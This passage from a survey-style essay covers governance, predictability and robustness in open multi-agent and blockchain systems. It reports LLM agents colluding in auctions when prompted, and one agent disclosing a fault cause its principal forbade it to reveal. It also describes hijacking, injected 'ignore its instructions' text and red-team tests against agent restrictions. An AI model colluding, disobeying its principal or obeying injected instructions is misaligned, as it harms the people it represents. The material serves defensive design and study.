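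To deter this agent, the operator could raise the chance of detection above one third, or limit the size of deals so that cheating gains less than 6. It could also make agents keep more money in the system. For example, a marketplace might hold each payment to a seller for two weeks. A seller that earns 10 a day would then usually have about 140 at stake, which is enough to cover the fine of 50. However, honest sellers would also have to wait for their money. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to discover a fraud, because otherwise a cheat could withdraw everything first.

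A penalty can be larger if victims can pursue the agent's principal outside the system. Noriega and colleagues argue that a marketplace's rules ultimately apply to the people the agents represent. They compare this to a business owner who remains responsible for a government filing that an accountant prepared. Such a penalty requires an identifiable principal and a court with jurisdiction over that principal.

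A fine can't correct a fault such as misreading a spreadsheet, but it can drive away honest participants. Suppose an honest agent makes an error that looks like cheating in 2% of its dealings, and the system detects a fifth of these errors. If the fine is 50, the agent loses an average of 0.02 × 0.2 × 50 = 0.20 per dealing. An agent that earns less than this per dealing would do better to leave.

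Checking less often doesn't reduce this cost. If the chance of detection falls to 0.05, the fine has to rise to 200 to deter the same cheats. Errors still cost the honest agent an average of 0.20 per dealing, but in rare, large losses that could ruin a small participant. Regimentation is better suited to faults, because software that discards late bids stops slow agents and dishonest ones equally well.

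### Who can enforce norms in an open society

A fine works only if someone can impose it. Davidsson sorted artificial societies into four classes, from closed to open, and worked with Stefan Johansson to examine who can do so in each class. They conclude in their paper in the AISB volume that the more open a society is, the more it has to rely on the agents' owners and designers for norm-governed behaviour. In more closed societies, the owners and designers of the environment can control that behaviour.

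The argument depends on what each of these four stakeholders can do. Davidsson and Johansson use the file-sharing service Kazaa as an example.

| Stakeholder | What it decides | In Kazaa |
|---|---|---|
| Agent owner | When the agent runs and what it should achieve | The users |
| Agent designer | How the agent chooses and carries out its actions | Sharman Networks, and developers of other versions such as Kazaa Lite K++ |
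| Environment owner | Who may enter and under what conditions | Sharman Networks |
| Environment designer | What agents are able to do there, and which penalties are possible | Consumer Empowerment, the company that originally designed it |

Owners can change their preferences while the system is running, but designers must make their choices beforehand. An owner's preference has no effect unless a designer has provided a way to express it. For example, an auction's owner can't fine late bidders if the designer didn't include a way to collect fines.

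In a closed society, the same people often design the agents and the environment, so they can build the rules into both. In a semi-closed society, the environment's owner runs every agent and controls what they do, although customers who feel cheated probably won't return. In a semi-open society, the owner can't control how outsiders' agents make decisions, but can expel agents that misbehave if the designer has provided a way to do so.

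In an open society, even expulsion is difficult. Designers can offer a common protocol, but agents may choose not to use it, and there is no gatekeeper to keep them out. Enforcement is therefore mostly left to individual agents, such as a web server that closes its connection to a troublesome visitor. Agents can also form coalitions that follow shared norms. However, Davidsson and Johansson argue that rational agents won't build such coalitions unless their owners and designers want them to be cooperative, because each agent could gain by exploiting the others. They find this paradoxical, because open societies probably need norms the most.

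The claim about coalitions is too strong as a general rule, but it is more plausible for fully open systems. In Friedman and Resnick's model, selfish players cooperate as long as nobody can escape a bad record. In a fully open system, cheats can escape theirs by taking a new identity.

Kazaa shows that an environment's owner may have limited power even in a semi-open society. Sharman Networks bundled advertising software with its program, and other developers distributed versions without it. Sharman tried to shut down the sites offering these versions, but Davidsson and Johansson report that it had little success.

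The conclusion also depends partly on how they define an open society. They write that if the members agree on punishments and build them into the environment, the society becomes more like a semi-open one. A proof-of-stake blockchain is hard to classify on this basis. Anyone with enough money can join and nobody owns the environment, yet the software can destroy the stakes of members who sign contradictory histories. The environment can therefore enforce rules even with free entry, provided that the software can detect the violation and the members have something inside the system that it can take.

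Davidsson and Johansson suggest that environment designers calculate rewards and punishments that make the preferred behaviour stable. In effect, designers would have to satisfy the deterrence inequality for every kind of agent that might join. This is difficult when they don't know what each agent stands to gain, and Davidsson and Johansson expect agents to get better at exploiting weaknesses in the rules.

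### Two designs for dealing with strangers

An organisation that sends an agent into an open environment usually can't punish the other agents there, but it can decide what its own agent can do. Reid and colleagues describe two designs for this situation that they regard as polar opposites.

The first is to restrict what the agent can do. The organisation gives it only tools that can't cause serious harm, even when used together, and makes it follow fixed procedures or answer only from approved documents. Reid and colleagues' examples include an agent that helps customers choose from a shop's catalogue and one that turns submitted documents into structured data. This is regimentation applied to the organisation's own agent. If a shop's agent can only approve refunds of up to $50, a hostile customer that takes complete control of it still can't get a refund of $5,000.

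When one agent passes work to another, the organisation can require a structured handoff, a message in a fixed format that software can check and record. For example, a refund request might contain only an order number, an amount and one of five reasons, which leaves no room for text telling the next agent to ignore its instructions. However, the order number or reason could still be false, and customers whose problem fits none of the five reasons might get no help.

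Reid and colleagues also recommend two kinds of test. In one, testers play a hostile counterparty. In the other, they take the place of the agent's own language model and try to get around the restrictions placed on the agent. The second is especially useful because it shows how much damage the restrictions would prevent if the model failed completely.

The organisation can apply all of these controls on its own, but they make the agent less useful for tasks its designers did not anticipate. This loss may be small for now, since according to Reid and colleagues it is still unclear whether organisations have viable uses for highly autonomous agents that deal with the public.

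Under the second design, polycentric governance, the agent can act broadly within voluntary shared standards. It must be able to connect to shared infrastructure such as an identity register, find other agents that use the same standards, and check that they do. A purchasing agent could then buy from a seller that the agent's designers had never heard of.

Exposure limits reduce the damage if an unverified seller is dishonest. An organisation might allow its agent to risk $500 with any one unverified seller, but an attacker with 100 identities could still take $50,000. A total limit of $2,000 across all unverified sellers would prevent this. It would also prevent the agent from placing a $500 order with a fifth unverified seller, even an honest one, while the first four $500 orders were outstanding.

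Circuit breakers, an idea borrowed from financial markets, stop an agent that acts too often, spends too much or uses a tool too many times. Suppose a purchasing agent normally makes 20 purchases an hour, and the limit is 60. If someone hijacked the agent and made it buy something every second, the circuit breaker would stop it after a minute. But the limit might also stop an agent that is working properly on an unusually busy day, and it wouldn't catch a hijacked agent that kept to the normal rate. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that choosing these limits is difficult.

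No single organisation can provide the shared infrastructure on its own. Someone has to issue identities, tool publishers have to sign their releases, and registries have to withdraw compromised tools. Otherwise, one malicious update to a popular tool could reach agents at dozens of unconnected organisations. The standards are more developed than the infrastructure, as is also the case for agents' credentials.

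Agents can also attack or influence the infrastructure meant to verify them. Reid and colleagues cite UK AI Security Institute research on tools offered through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The share of these tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Human reviewers may struggle to keep up if agents can produce tools much faster than people can, although AI authorship is not evidence of malice.

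| Control | Who can apply it | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow action set | The agent's own organisation | Tasks that the designers did not anticipate |
| Structured handoffs | The organisation for its own agents; both sides for messages between organisations | Information that doesn't fit the format |
| Exposure limits | The agent's own organisation | Large deals with honest strangers |
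| Circuit breakers on one agent | The agent's own organisation | Legitimate work during false alarms |
| Circuit breakers across platforms | Many operators acting together | Some of each operator's independence, and honest users' business during a halt |
| Shared identities and signed tools | Standards bodies, infrastructure operators and participants together | Dealings with agents that have not adopted the standards |

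Circuit breakers that span platforms are the hardest of these controls to set up. No single operator can stop a failure spreading through several registries and marketplaces, and Reid and colleagues found that operators have no forum for coordinating a response. It is also unclear whether an operator would be legally protected if it stopped everyone's business to contain the failure.

In practice, the two designs are less opposed than Reid and colleagues suggest. An exposure limit is itself a restriction on what an agent can do. An organisation could also combine the two by letting its agent search the whole web but pay only verified sellers. Until the shared infrastructure matures, an organisation that chooses polycentric governance will have to rely mainly on the limits it places on its own agent.

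## The argument that openness costs predictability

A company that restricts what its agent can do can better predict how the agent will behave, but can use it for fewer jobs. Davidsson claims that open agent societies support flexibility while closed ones support stability. This implies that whole systems face a similar trade-off, becoming harder to predict as strangers can join more freely. Whether that is true depends on what people mean by predictability and adaptability, since each word has several meanings.

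### Three kinds of predictability

Predictability is how narrowly someone can bound a system's future behaviour. In a marketplace with 1,000 sellers, it could mean predicting what one seller will do, predicting what all the sellers will do together, or guaranteeing something that holds whatever the sellers do.

A buyer who needs a part by Friday cares about individual predictability, meaning whether one seller will ship it. A courier firm deciding how many vans to hire needs only aggregate predictability, meaning how many parcels all the sellers will ship in total. If 1,000 sellers each have one order a day and independently ship it 90% of the time, the firm can expect between about 881 and 919 parcels on 95% of days, although nobody can tell which sellers will fail.

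A worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on such averages. If the marketplace holds every payment until the goods arrive, no buyer pays for goods that never come, even if all 1,000 sellers are dishonest. But the guarantee doesn't help the courier firm.

Making each agent more predictable can make the whole system less predictable. Suppose the marketplace made every seller use the same certified agent. Buyers would know more about each seller, because testers could concentrate on a single program. But all the agents would mishandle the same orders, so the courier firm might collect 1,000 parcels on most days and almost none on a few.

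### Three kinds of adaptability

Adaptability is how well a system keeps working through changes that nobody planned for, whether in its membership, in the kinds of things participants do, or in surroundings such as demand or the law.

A stock exchange handles changes in membership easily, since trading continues when a firm leaves. It handles new kinds of conduct less well, because a trader who invents a new type of order can't use it until the exchange changes its rules. A small team of language-model agents may instead understand a request that nobody foresaw, but stop working when the only agent with the database password leaves.

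Pairing the three kinds of predictability with the three kinds of adaptability gives nine possible trade-offs, some of which may not be real.

### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind the supposed trade-off goes roughly as follows:

1. If anyone may join, the designer doesn't know how participants will act.
2. The system's behaviour depends on how its participants act.
3. The designer therefore can't bound the system's behaviour in advance.
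4. Restrictions that would bound it also remove participants or actions on which adaptability depends.

All four steps are plausible for an unmoderated message board, which displays whatever its users post. Each step has exceptions in the many other systems that do more than pass on their participants' behaviour.

### What a designer can know about strangers

The designer of an open system may still know something about its participants. A programming contest can publish every entrant's code, and even where the code is secret, the designer may know what participants want. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a buyer who values the item at $400 does best to bid $400, whatever the others do. A lower bid might lose the item and would not reduce the price if it won. A higher bid would change the outcome only by winning the item at a price above $400.

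Agents built on language models may also share habits. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked for different principals on tasks such as legal work and contract negotiation. Each agent had private documents and instructions and could reach the others only by message. The agents used 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Agents contacted one another mostly when the task's wording prompted them to, even though they could always consult a directory of the others. A designer could plan for these habits without knowing who had sent each agent.

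However, some conduct differed between models. When the researchers prompted buyers to collude, some models colluded in almost every market, while others consistently refused. Without such a prompt, none colluded. The designer of an open market may not know an agent's model or instructions, and so would not know which kind of buyer had joined. Collusion also makes the prediction about bids wrong. If three buyers value an item at $400, $370 and $300, the winner should pay $370. If the top two agree that the second will not bid, the winner pays $300.

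Knowing participants' incentives and habits therefore helps predict how most of them will behave but can't guarantee it, because a hostile principal can give its agent unusual goals or train it out of a common habit.

### Outcomes that a few participants cannot change

A group of ten that follows a suitable agreement procedure reaches the same decision whatever any three of its members do, so the claim that a system's behaviour depends on its participants' behaviour is too broad. The designer has to know how many members might lie but doesn't have to predict what they will say.

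A market's rules can have a similar effect. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' sealed-bid auctions, deceptive buyers lost to honest ones that bid the most they were authorised to pay, because the item always went to the highest authorised bid. Checks built into the system also caught errors that agents let through. In one task, software compared two sets of results and rejected a submission because the sets differed by as much as 13.76.

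The best reply is that such rules protect only what their designers thought to protect. In a dispute over poor service, a vendor and its client filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had told the client what caused the fault, even though its principal had forbidden it to. In another task, an agent marked a software package as malicious, but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway because nothing in the system made the warning binding.

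Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a system is only as reliable as its least reliable participant unless the protocol does the checking. This is slightly too pessimistic, since an unreliable agent does little harm if nobody uses its work. But it correctly implies that designers have to secure each property separately, and they can't design a check for behavior they haven't imagined. Worst-case guarantees are therefore easiest to keep when membership changes and hardest to keep when participants behave in new ways.

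### Crowds are predictable if their members fail separately

Even if the designer can't predict any individual, the whole population may be predictable because individual surprises cancel out. How well this works depends on the correlation between participants' failures, ρ. If each of n sellers ships with probability p, the share that ships typically differs from p by about

√(p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n).

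The table gives the result for sellers that ship 90% of the time.

| Sellers | Typical deviation if failures are independent | Typical deviation if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 percentage points | 9.9 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 9.5 |

If sellers fail independently, free entry improves aggregate predictability, because each extra seller makes the total steadier. If their failures have a correlation of only 0.1, adding sellers beyond the first hundred makes the total almost no steadier. Begin and colleagues measured correlations several times higher between agents on the same model. Those correlations were between errors on forecasting questions, so they don't show how often sellers would fail together, but they make it risky to assume independence.

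Free entry can also change the mix of participants. If 300 sellers that ship only half the time join the original 1,000, the expected share falls from 90% to about 81%, and the courier firm could not have foreseen the drop from last month's records. The total is also harder to predict if one seller handles half of all orders, because it then depends heavily on that seller, however many small ones there are.

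Unpredictable individuals therefore do not imply an unbounded system when participants are numerous, similar in size and largely independent, and their mix changes slowly. Free entry tends to increase the number of participants but does not guarantee any of the other conditions. An attacker that controls many identities can violate all of them at once.

### Restrictions that let more people in

Some restrictions increase participation by making a system easier to join and to use in new ways. The Internet Protocol fixes the format of the packets that computers send one another, and the network forwards packets regardless of their purpose. Because everyone used this format, Tim Berners-Lee could introduce the web around 1990 without asking network operators to change their equipment.

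A defender of the trade-off can answer that these rules constrain behavior very little. The Internet Protocol doesn't guarantee that a packet will arrive or that its contents are honest. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that replacing a standard protocol for messages between agents with a simple relay made no systematic difference to the results. Two agents could exchange a fact correctly and then file contradictory records, because the protocol didn't compare them. On this view, the rules that widen participation only govern the format of messages, and predictable conduct comes from rules that keep people out.

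A restriction can support openness if it removes a risk that was keeping honest participants away. For example, card networks let customers recover payments for goods that never arrive. This limits customers' losses and presumably makes them more willing to buy from unfamiliar shops. Holding payments until delivery probably has the same effect.

Common rules are hard to replace, though, once everyone depends on them. The 1981 version of the Internet Protocol allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. In the 1990s, engineers published a successor with far more addresses, yet much of the Internet still relies on the old version. The fixed format helped the network adapt to new members and uses, but made it slower to adapt when addresses ran short.

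### Closed systems also surprise their owners

Teams of agents under one owner can also be unpredictable, which suggests that openness is not the main cause of unpredictability. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected more than 1,600 recorded runs from seven frameworks for building teams of language-model agents. They studied 150 of the runs closely and identified 14 kinds of failure, which they grouped into poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Six of the teams, running on GPT-4o or Claude 3, failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks, even though no outside agents had joined them. The teams did different tasks, so these rates don't show which was best, and newer models may do better.

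A team that fails often can still be predictable in aggregate. If it fails on 60% of its tasks every month, its owner can plan around that rate. The owner may also be able to predict how the team will fail. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one team whose members criticised one another's forecasts until a correct minority view disappeared, and another whose members passed work down a line until it produced a confident forecast from evidence nobody had checked. Both failures fit the teams' structures. The paper says that predicting a team's most likely failure from its design "appears feasible", but it bases this on a handful of cases explained after the fact.

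Some of the unpredictability comes from adaptability inside the system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that language-model agents are more flexible than conventional automation, and that this flexibility often makes them less predictable. They also warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, even when one organisation configures them all. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) points out that teams that learn to organise themselves can settle on different structures because of their training data and chance. Training the same team twice could therefore produce two different structures.

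The best defence of closed systems is that their owners can correct them. When Cemri and colleagues changed the design of ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, its success rate rose by 9.4% in one test and 15.6% in another. An owner can also read every agent's logs, repeat a failed task and stop making changes once the team works well. Being able to stop matters because when Shekkizhar and colleagues added specialists to teams of agents, the newcomers often disrupted a working division of labour, even though all the agents were cooperating. An owner can test each new agent before adding it, whereas the designer of an open system usually discovers such problems only after the agent has joined.

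The trade-off therefore applies to particular properties more than to whole systems. Openness makes a property hard to predict when it depends on participants' private choices and no rule can enforce it. In an auction, for example, openness usually makes it hard to predict whether the goods will match their description, but not whether a late bid will count, because the auction's software determines that.

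### Admitting strangers through a gate

A semi-open society keeps a register of members, which makes agreement procedures usable if each name belongs to a different party. But checking newcomers slows the society's adaptation to changing membership. If admission takes a day, an outside agent that could have fixed an urgent fault in ten minutes arrives too late.

Controlling who enters does less to prevent problems caused by what members hide from one another. Shekkizhar and colleagues chose every participant in their experiments, but the agents still disclosed secrets, accepted false claims and filed inconsistent records, because they served different principals and held private information. The same problems would presumably occur among the members of a semi-open society. Its owner could reduce some of them by adding checks, such as refusing any contract unless both sides' copies matched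 line by line.

### Rules that participants can change

Rules that suit one set of conditions may fail under another. Alexander Artikis, Jeremy Pitt and colleagues developed a way for participants to change a system's rules while it runs, but only within limits that the designer sets beforehand.

The designer divides the rules into a fixed core and adjustable parts. In a marketplace, the adjustable parts might be the delay before sellers receive their money (1 to 30 days), the fine for late delivery ($0 to $100 in steps of $10), and whether large orders need approval. That allows 30 × 11 × 2 = 660 sets of rules, few enough for the designer to test them all before the marketplace opens.

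To change the rules, a participant starts a separate procedure, such as a vote or a structured debate. Other rules determine who may start it and what role each participant has. Participants can start a higher-level procedure to change the voting method, but the number of levels is finite, so the rules at the top level stay fixed.

The system can also reject proposals that are too far from the present rules. Suppose each day of delay and each $10 of the fine count as one unit of distance, and a single change may cover at most five units. Participants could raise the delay from 14 days to 16 and the fine from $20 to $40, a distance of four. Raising the delay from 14 days to 30 would take at least four votes. The distance limit gives people who dislike the trend time to object or leave, but only the permitted ranges limit where the rules can end up.

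Carr's *Executable specification of adaptive open norm-governed computational systems* (2011) takes this idea further by allowing a finite number of rule changes and environment states. Participants can use a statistical model of how the system moves between them to calculate in advance what they can expect to gain from any fixed plan for changing the rules. If a plan assigns one of four sets of rules to each of three levels of demand, there are 4³ = 64 plans to compare. However, the calculation can't cover situations missing from the model, and people want adaptable systems in large part to handle unforeseen situations.

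Formal proof has a similar limitation. *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, a survey of this line of work, explains that its software for proving properties assumes that every variable has a finite set of values known from the start. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of variables, so each agent that joins makes the proof harder. If each agent adds three yes-or-no variables, ten agents produce about a billion combinations, and an eleventh multiplies that by eight.

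Rule changes also take time to spread. In 2009, Serban and Minsky examined systems in which many separate controllers enforce the rules. During a change, some controllers may still apply the old version while others apply the new one, so participants may briefly be subject to different rules.

Some evidence suggests that self-government can work. Pitt and colleagues simulated agents that shared a limited resource under up to six principles that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom had found in successful human communities, such as letting people affected by the rules help change them. The more of these principles the agents used, the more likely they were to preserve the resource and keep a large membership. But the researchers supplied both the agents and the principles. In an open system where anyone can create unlimited identities, one party could create enough voters to choose whichever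 permitted rules suited it.

### Trust as a measure of uncertainty

A system can measure how uncertain each participant's behaviour is and plan for it, instead of restricting participants. Wolfgang Reif and colleagues took this approach in 2016 for open self-organising systems, which arrange their own structure as they run. In one version, a trust value records how far an agent's results usually differ from its promises. A second value, which they call predictability, records how much that difference varies.

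For example, two solar power plants might each have a promised output of 100 kilowatts. The first delivers 80 on average and typically varies by 5, while the second delivers 95 on average but typically varies by 30. The first falls further short on average, but it is easier to plan around. Allowing for twice the typical variation, the operator can expect between 70 and 90 kilowatts from the first plant and between 35 and 155 from the second.

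The operator may not want to exclude either plant, because solar power is cheap. Reif and colleagues suggest spreading unreliable participants evenly across groups. A network with 80 controllable plants and 20 solar plants could form ten groups, each with eight controllable plants and two solar plants. Each group could then probably balance its own output. If the solar plants instead formed two groups of their own, those groups couldn't make up for lost output on a cloudy day. Spreading them evenly accommodates varied participants and keeps the total fairly predictable without requiring any individual plant to become more reliable.

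Like reputation, this method works better against faults than against malice. Even accidental failures can undermine it if they are correlated, as when a single bank of clouds covers all 20 solar plants.

### Side effects of making a system robust

Measures meant to protect an open system can make it less open or harder to predict. Jin, Kannengießer and colleagues reviewed research on how agents can work together reliably in open systems in *Tackling Challenges of Robustness Measures for Autonomous Agent Collaboration*. They found 167 relevant publications and analysed 43, stopping when the last eight revealed nothing new. They identified 21 problems with existing measures and 24 proposed solutions. The table shows some of the side effects.

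| Measure | Intended benefit | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Severe penalties | Fewer violations | Agents stay away if a penalty could exceed what they gain by taking part |
| Entry fees | Money to pay for monitoring | The money may run out if too few newcomers arrive |
| New or revised rules | Control over conduct that the old rules missed | Most systems have to stop and restart, which can break up groups that are working together |
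| Decisions that need every member's reply | Full agreement | The group may wait forever for a member that has left |
| Ratings on a public ledger | Records that are hard to alter | Confidential data may become visible, and each entry can cost a fee |

A safeguard funded by entry fees can depend on the instability it is supposed to manage. Suppose a marketplace spends $2 a month monitoring each of its 1,000 members and charges newcomers $20 to join. It needs 100 newcomers a month to cover the cost. If its members are satisfied and stay, and few others want to join, the membership becomes more predictable but the monitoring runs out of money. A monthly fee would avoid this, but honest members would have to pay it for as long as they stayed.

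Some proposed solutions restrict adaptability in other ways. In one, agents must ask permission before they act, and software simulates the result and refuses any action that would leave the group insecure. This could stop malicious agents that work together, but it could also block a useful new action that the simulation represented badly, and it would delay every action.

Other solutions seem to require less of a trade-off. Groups can use agreement procedures that continue when members are absent, and specialized languages for writing rules can let a system change its rules without restarting. Jin and colleagues did not compare the benefits and drawbacks of each measure, and they call for research to quantify them.

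## Where the trade-off has been proved or measured

Most claims about openness and predictability come without numbers, but a few of the conflicts can be calculated. A group that has to decide without knowing who is present may lose a worst-case guarantee. When trust scores give old behaviour little or no weight, a buyer may lose the ability to predict what an individual seller will do. Agents that average their numbers while members come and go may never settle on a single number.

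### Deciding without knowing who is present

Many agreement procedures put safety first, so a group that uses one may stall while messages are late but never makes contradictory decisions. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2020) proved in *Resource Pools and the CAP Theorem* that this compromise is impossible if the group must also keep working when an unpredictable number of members take part, even if all of them are honest.

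The theorem is that no blockchain procedure can be adaptive and also have finality. A procedure is adaptive if it keeps confirming new decisions while the network works normally, without knowing how much computing power or money is behind the participants. It has finality if confirmed decisions don't contradict one another even when the network fails for an unknown length of time, apart from a small chance of error that the designer chooses. *A General Framework for the Security Analysis of Blockchain Protocols* (2020) contains a later version of the theorem, which uses "partition secure" instead of "finality".

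If 60 members of a group of 100 honest members fall silent, the other 40 can't tell whether the 60 have left or the network has split and the 60 are still working on the other side. The 40 receive the same messages in both cases, so they have to act the same way in both. An adaptive group must keep confirming payments after members leave, so the 40 also keep confirming them when the network has split. The 60 do the same, because they can't tell whether the 40 have left. A customer could then spend the same money once on each side, and each side would confirm its own payment.

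Random choices don't solve the problem. If each side confirms something within an hour with probability above 3/4, both sides do so during an hour-long split with probability above 1/2. Waiting longer before confirming doesn't help either, because a split can outlast any waiting period the designer chooses.

A group that knows it has 100 members can avoid contradictory decisions by requiring 67 votes for each one. If a network failure splits the group 60 to 40, neither side has enough votes, so neither can decide anything until the network recovers. But if the 60 have left permanently, the remaining 40 can never make another decision. The group keeps its guarantee against contradictions even in the worst case, but loses some of its ability to adapt to changes in membership.

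Bitcoin is designed the opposite way. Its miners don't know how much computing power is competing with theirs, and they keep adding blocks however little remains. If a failure cut off 40% of the computing power from the rest for five hours, the smaller side would add about 12 blocks and the larger side about 18, since Bitcoin normally adds a block every ten minutes. When the connection returned, everyone would switch to the longer version of the ledger. Payments that appeared only in the shorter version would drop out of the ledger, including some with six or more blocks after them, a common standard for treating a payment as safe.

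The theorem resembles the CAP theorem about web services, which Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002. Under the CAP theorem, a service that has to answer every request even while its network is split can't keep its answers consistent. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden require less, because they let a group pause during a split. But if the members don't know how many others to expect, they can't tell that a split is happening, so they don't know when to pause.

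### Four settings

How much a group can guarantee depends on what it knows about its participants. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) distinguishes four settings. The table shows the share of computing power or locked-up money that dishonest participants can control before agreement becomes impossible. Shares of identities would mean little, because participants can create as many identities as they like in every setting except the permissioned one.

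| Setting | What the group knows | Example | If messages arrive within a known time | If the network may split for an unknown time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully permissionless | Nothing about who is taking part | Bitcoin | Less than 1/2, using random choices | Impossible, even without liars |
| Dynamically available | A changing list of members, any of whom may be inactive | Ouroboros | Less than 1/2 | Impossible, even without liars |
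| Quasi-permissionless | A changing list whose honest members are all active | Algorand | Less than 1/2 | Less than 1/3 |
| Permissioned | A fixed list whose honest members are all active | Tendermint | Less than 1/2 | Less than 1/3 |

In the dynamically available setting, the list shows which members have locked up money, but most of them may be offline. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (2024) assumes only that, in this setting, if any honest member has money locked up, at least one such member is active. The argument about 100 members still applies, because the list doesn't show who is online. In the quasi-permissionless setting, honest members never go offline, so silence means a fault or a network problem, and the group can safely wait.

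Even when messages always arrive within a known time, any deterministic procedure for a fully permissionless group can run forever if a tiny share of the computing power belongs to participants whose only fault is sending messages late. In the proof, new participants arrive at every step and leave immediately, and nobody can tell whether one of them sent a message late or the network delivered it late. Random choices make an endless run very unlikely, and Bitcoin relies on them. A list of members also helps because the group can ignore everyone who isn't on it, which limits the number of possible faulty participants.

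If members on the list may be inactive, the group can't decide as fast as its network allows. Suppose messages usually take a tenth of a second but may take up to ten seconds. Members that have heard nothing from the others after a second can't tell whether the others are inactive or slow. If they decide right away, they risk contradicting the others, so decision time has to depend on the ten-second limit even when every message is fast. A quasi-permissionless group can avoid this delay.

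Inactive members also make it harder to assign blame. In the quasi-permissionless setting, one procedure leaves evidence against holders of at least a third of the stake whenever honest members confirm contradictory histories. Joachim Neu, Ertem Nusret Tas and David Tse proved that no procedure can guarantee such evidence if members may be inactive and liars may control half the stake or more. This limits the use of deposits, since a system can fairly confiscate a deposit only if it can prove who misbehaved.

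Requiring honest members to stay active doesn't prevent every attack. A member that sells its stake and leaves has no more use for its old digital keys. An attacker who obtains enough of these keys can write an alternative history that starts when the former members still held the money. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden proved that every proof-of-stake procedure is vulnerable to this attack if it uses only tools that work the same way at any time, such as ordinary digital signatures. In that case, a newcomer shown both histories couldn't tell which came first.

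### How Ethereum combines the two approaches

Ethereum tries to offer both properties by letting users follow either the latest chain or only the part of it that is final. Every 12 seconds, one member may add a block, and other members vote on which version of the chain to extend. The chain can keep growing even when many members are silent. Members also vote on checkpoints, one for each epoch of 32 blocks, or about 6.4 minutes. When holders of two thirds of the stake have supported a checkpoint and the one after it, the blocks up to the earlier checkpoint become final.

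Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden describe this as an attempt to work in both the dynamically available setting, while messages arrive on time, and the quasi-permissionless setting, when the network may split. It doesn't contradict their theorem, because neither answer has both properties. During a split, the newest blocks on the two sides may conflict, while no new blocks become final. Users decide which answer to rely on. A café can accept a payment in the newest block, and an exchange about to pay out millions can wait for finality.

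Ethereum's finality stalled on 11 and 12 May 2023. The *mainnet postmortems* for Prysm, a widely used program for running an Ethereum member, give delays of four epochs (about 26 minutes) on the first day and nine (about 58 minutes) on the second. EthStaker's *Finality issue May 2023* (2023), a notice for people who run members, gives three and eight epochs. According to Prysm's reports, the network recovered both times without intervention. EthStaker credits software updates with resolving the underlying problem.

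The trouble began with votes that were valid but out of date. According to *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*, Prysm and another program, Teku, had to recompute past states of the ledger to check these votes, and the work overloaded both programs. The news site Blockworks reported that participation fell to 30.7% in one epoch, less than half of what finality requires. The chain of newest blocks kept growing, although some blocks were missing. A developer quoted in The Block's *Ethereum's beacon chain suffers another finality issue* said that the remaining blocks weren't close to full and that people could have made payments throughout.

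The second stall lasted long enough to trigger a penalty called the inactivity leak for the first time. According to Sigma Prime's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, the leak starts after more than four epochs without finality and takes money from validators, Ethereum's voting members, that fail to vote. The penalties grow with the square of the elapsed time, so short stalls cost little. Blockworks put the total penalties in May 2023 at about 28 ether, Ethereum's currency, and the average at about $0.27 per validator.

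The leak lets the network recover when many members leave for good. If 40 of 100 equal members disappear, the other 60 hold less than the two thirds of the stake needed to make anything final. The leak shrinks the missing members' combined stake, and once it has fallen from 40 to 30, the 60 hold two thirds of what remains. But the 40 might still be active on the other side of a network split, where their version of the ledger would show the 60 as missing. Once the leak in that version had cut the 60 members' combined stake to 20, the 40 would also hold two thirds, and the two sides could make contradictory histories final. This would take weeks, so people would have time to intervene. Still, as the theorem predicts, a rule that lets finality adapt to departures makes it unsafe in a long enough split.

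Shared software makes stalls more likely. Blockworks' *Ethereum Finality Hiccup a 'Fire Drill' That 'Could Have Been Avoided'* reports the view that finality would have continued if every program had served less than a third of the validators. Prysm and Lighthouse each served more than that. Finality tolerates the absence of up to a third of the stake, but one bug in a program this popular can remove more than a third at once. Agents that all run on one language model have the same weakness.

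Later incidents also involved shared software. In February 2025, several programs had the same configuration mistake during an upgrade of Holesky, an Ethereum test network, which then went without finality for about two weeks. In December 2025, a fault in Prysm disrupted the main network shortly after the Fulu upgrade. At the lowest point, about three quarters of the validators were still voting, so finality continued, but only narrowly. Prysm's developers date the incident to epochs 411439 to 411480, about four and a half hours, by the end of which participation was above 95% again.

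### How quickly a trust score should forget

A buyer that scores a seller also has to judge whether several bad dealings in a row mean the seller has turned dishonest or are just bad luck. A score that counts all past dealings equally reacts very slowly to betrayal, so many trust models give old dealings less weight. Lygizou and Kalles describe two common methods. A sliding window keeps only a fixed number of recent dealings, while a forgetting factor keeps them all but gradually reduces their influence.

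With a forgetting factor, the buyer updates the score after each dealing:

new score = w × old score + (1 − w) × result.

The result is 1 for a good dealing and 0 for a bad one, and w is the weight on the past. A seller with a perfect record has a score of 1, and k bad dealings in a row reduce it to wᵏ. If an honest seller succeeds with probability p, its score varies around p with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of

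√(p(1 − p)(1 − w) / (1 + w)).

The table compares two weights, using an honest seller that succeeds 80% of the time.

| | w = 0.9 | w = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad dealings in a row that bring a perfect score below 0.7 | 4 | 36 |
| Bad dealings in a row that bring a perfect score below 0.5 | 7 | 69 |
| Standard deviation of the honest seller's score | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Share of the time that the honest seller's score is below 0.7 | About 14% | Less than 0.1% |

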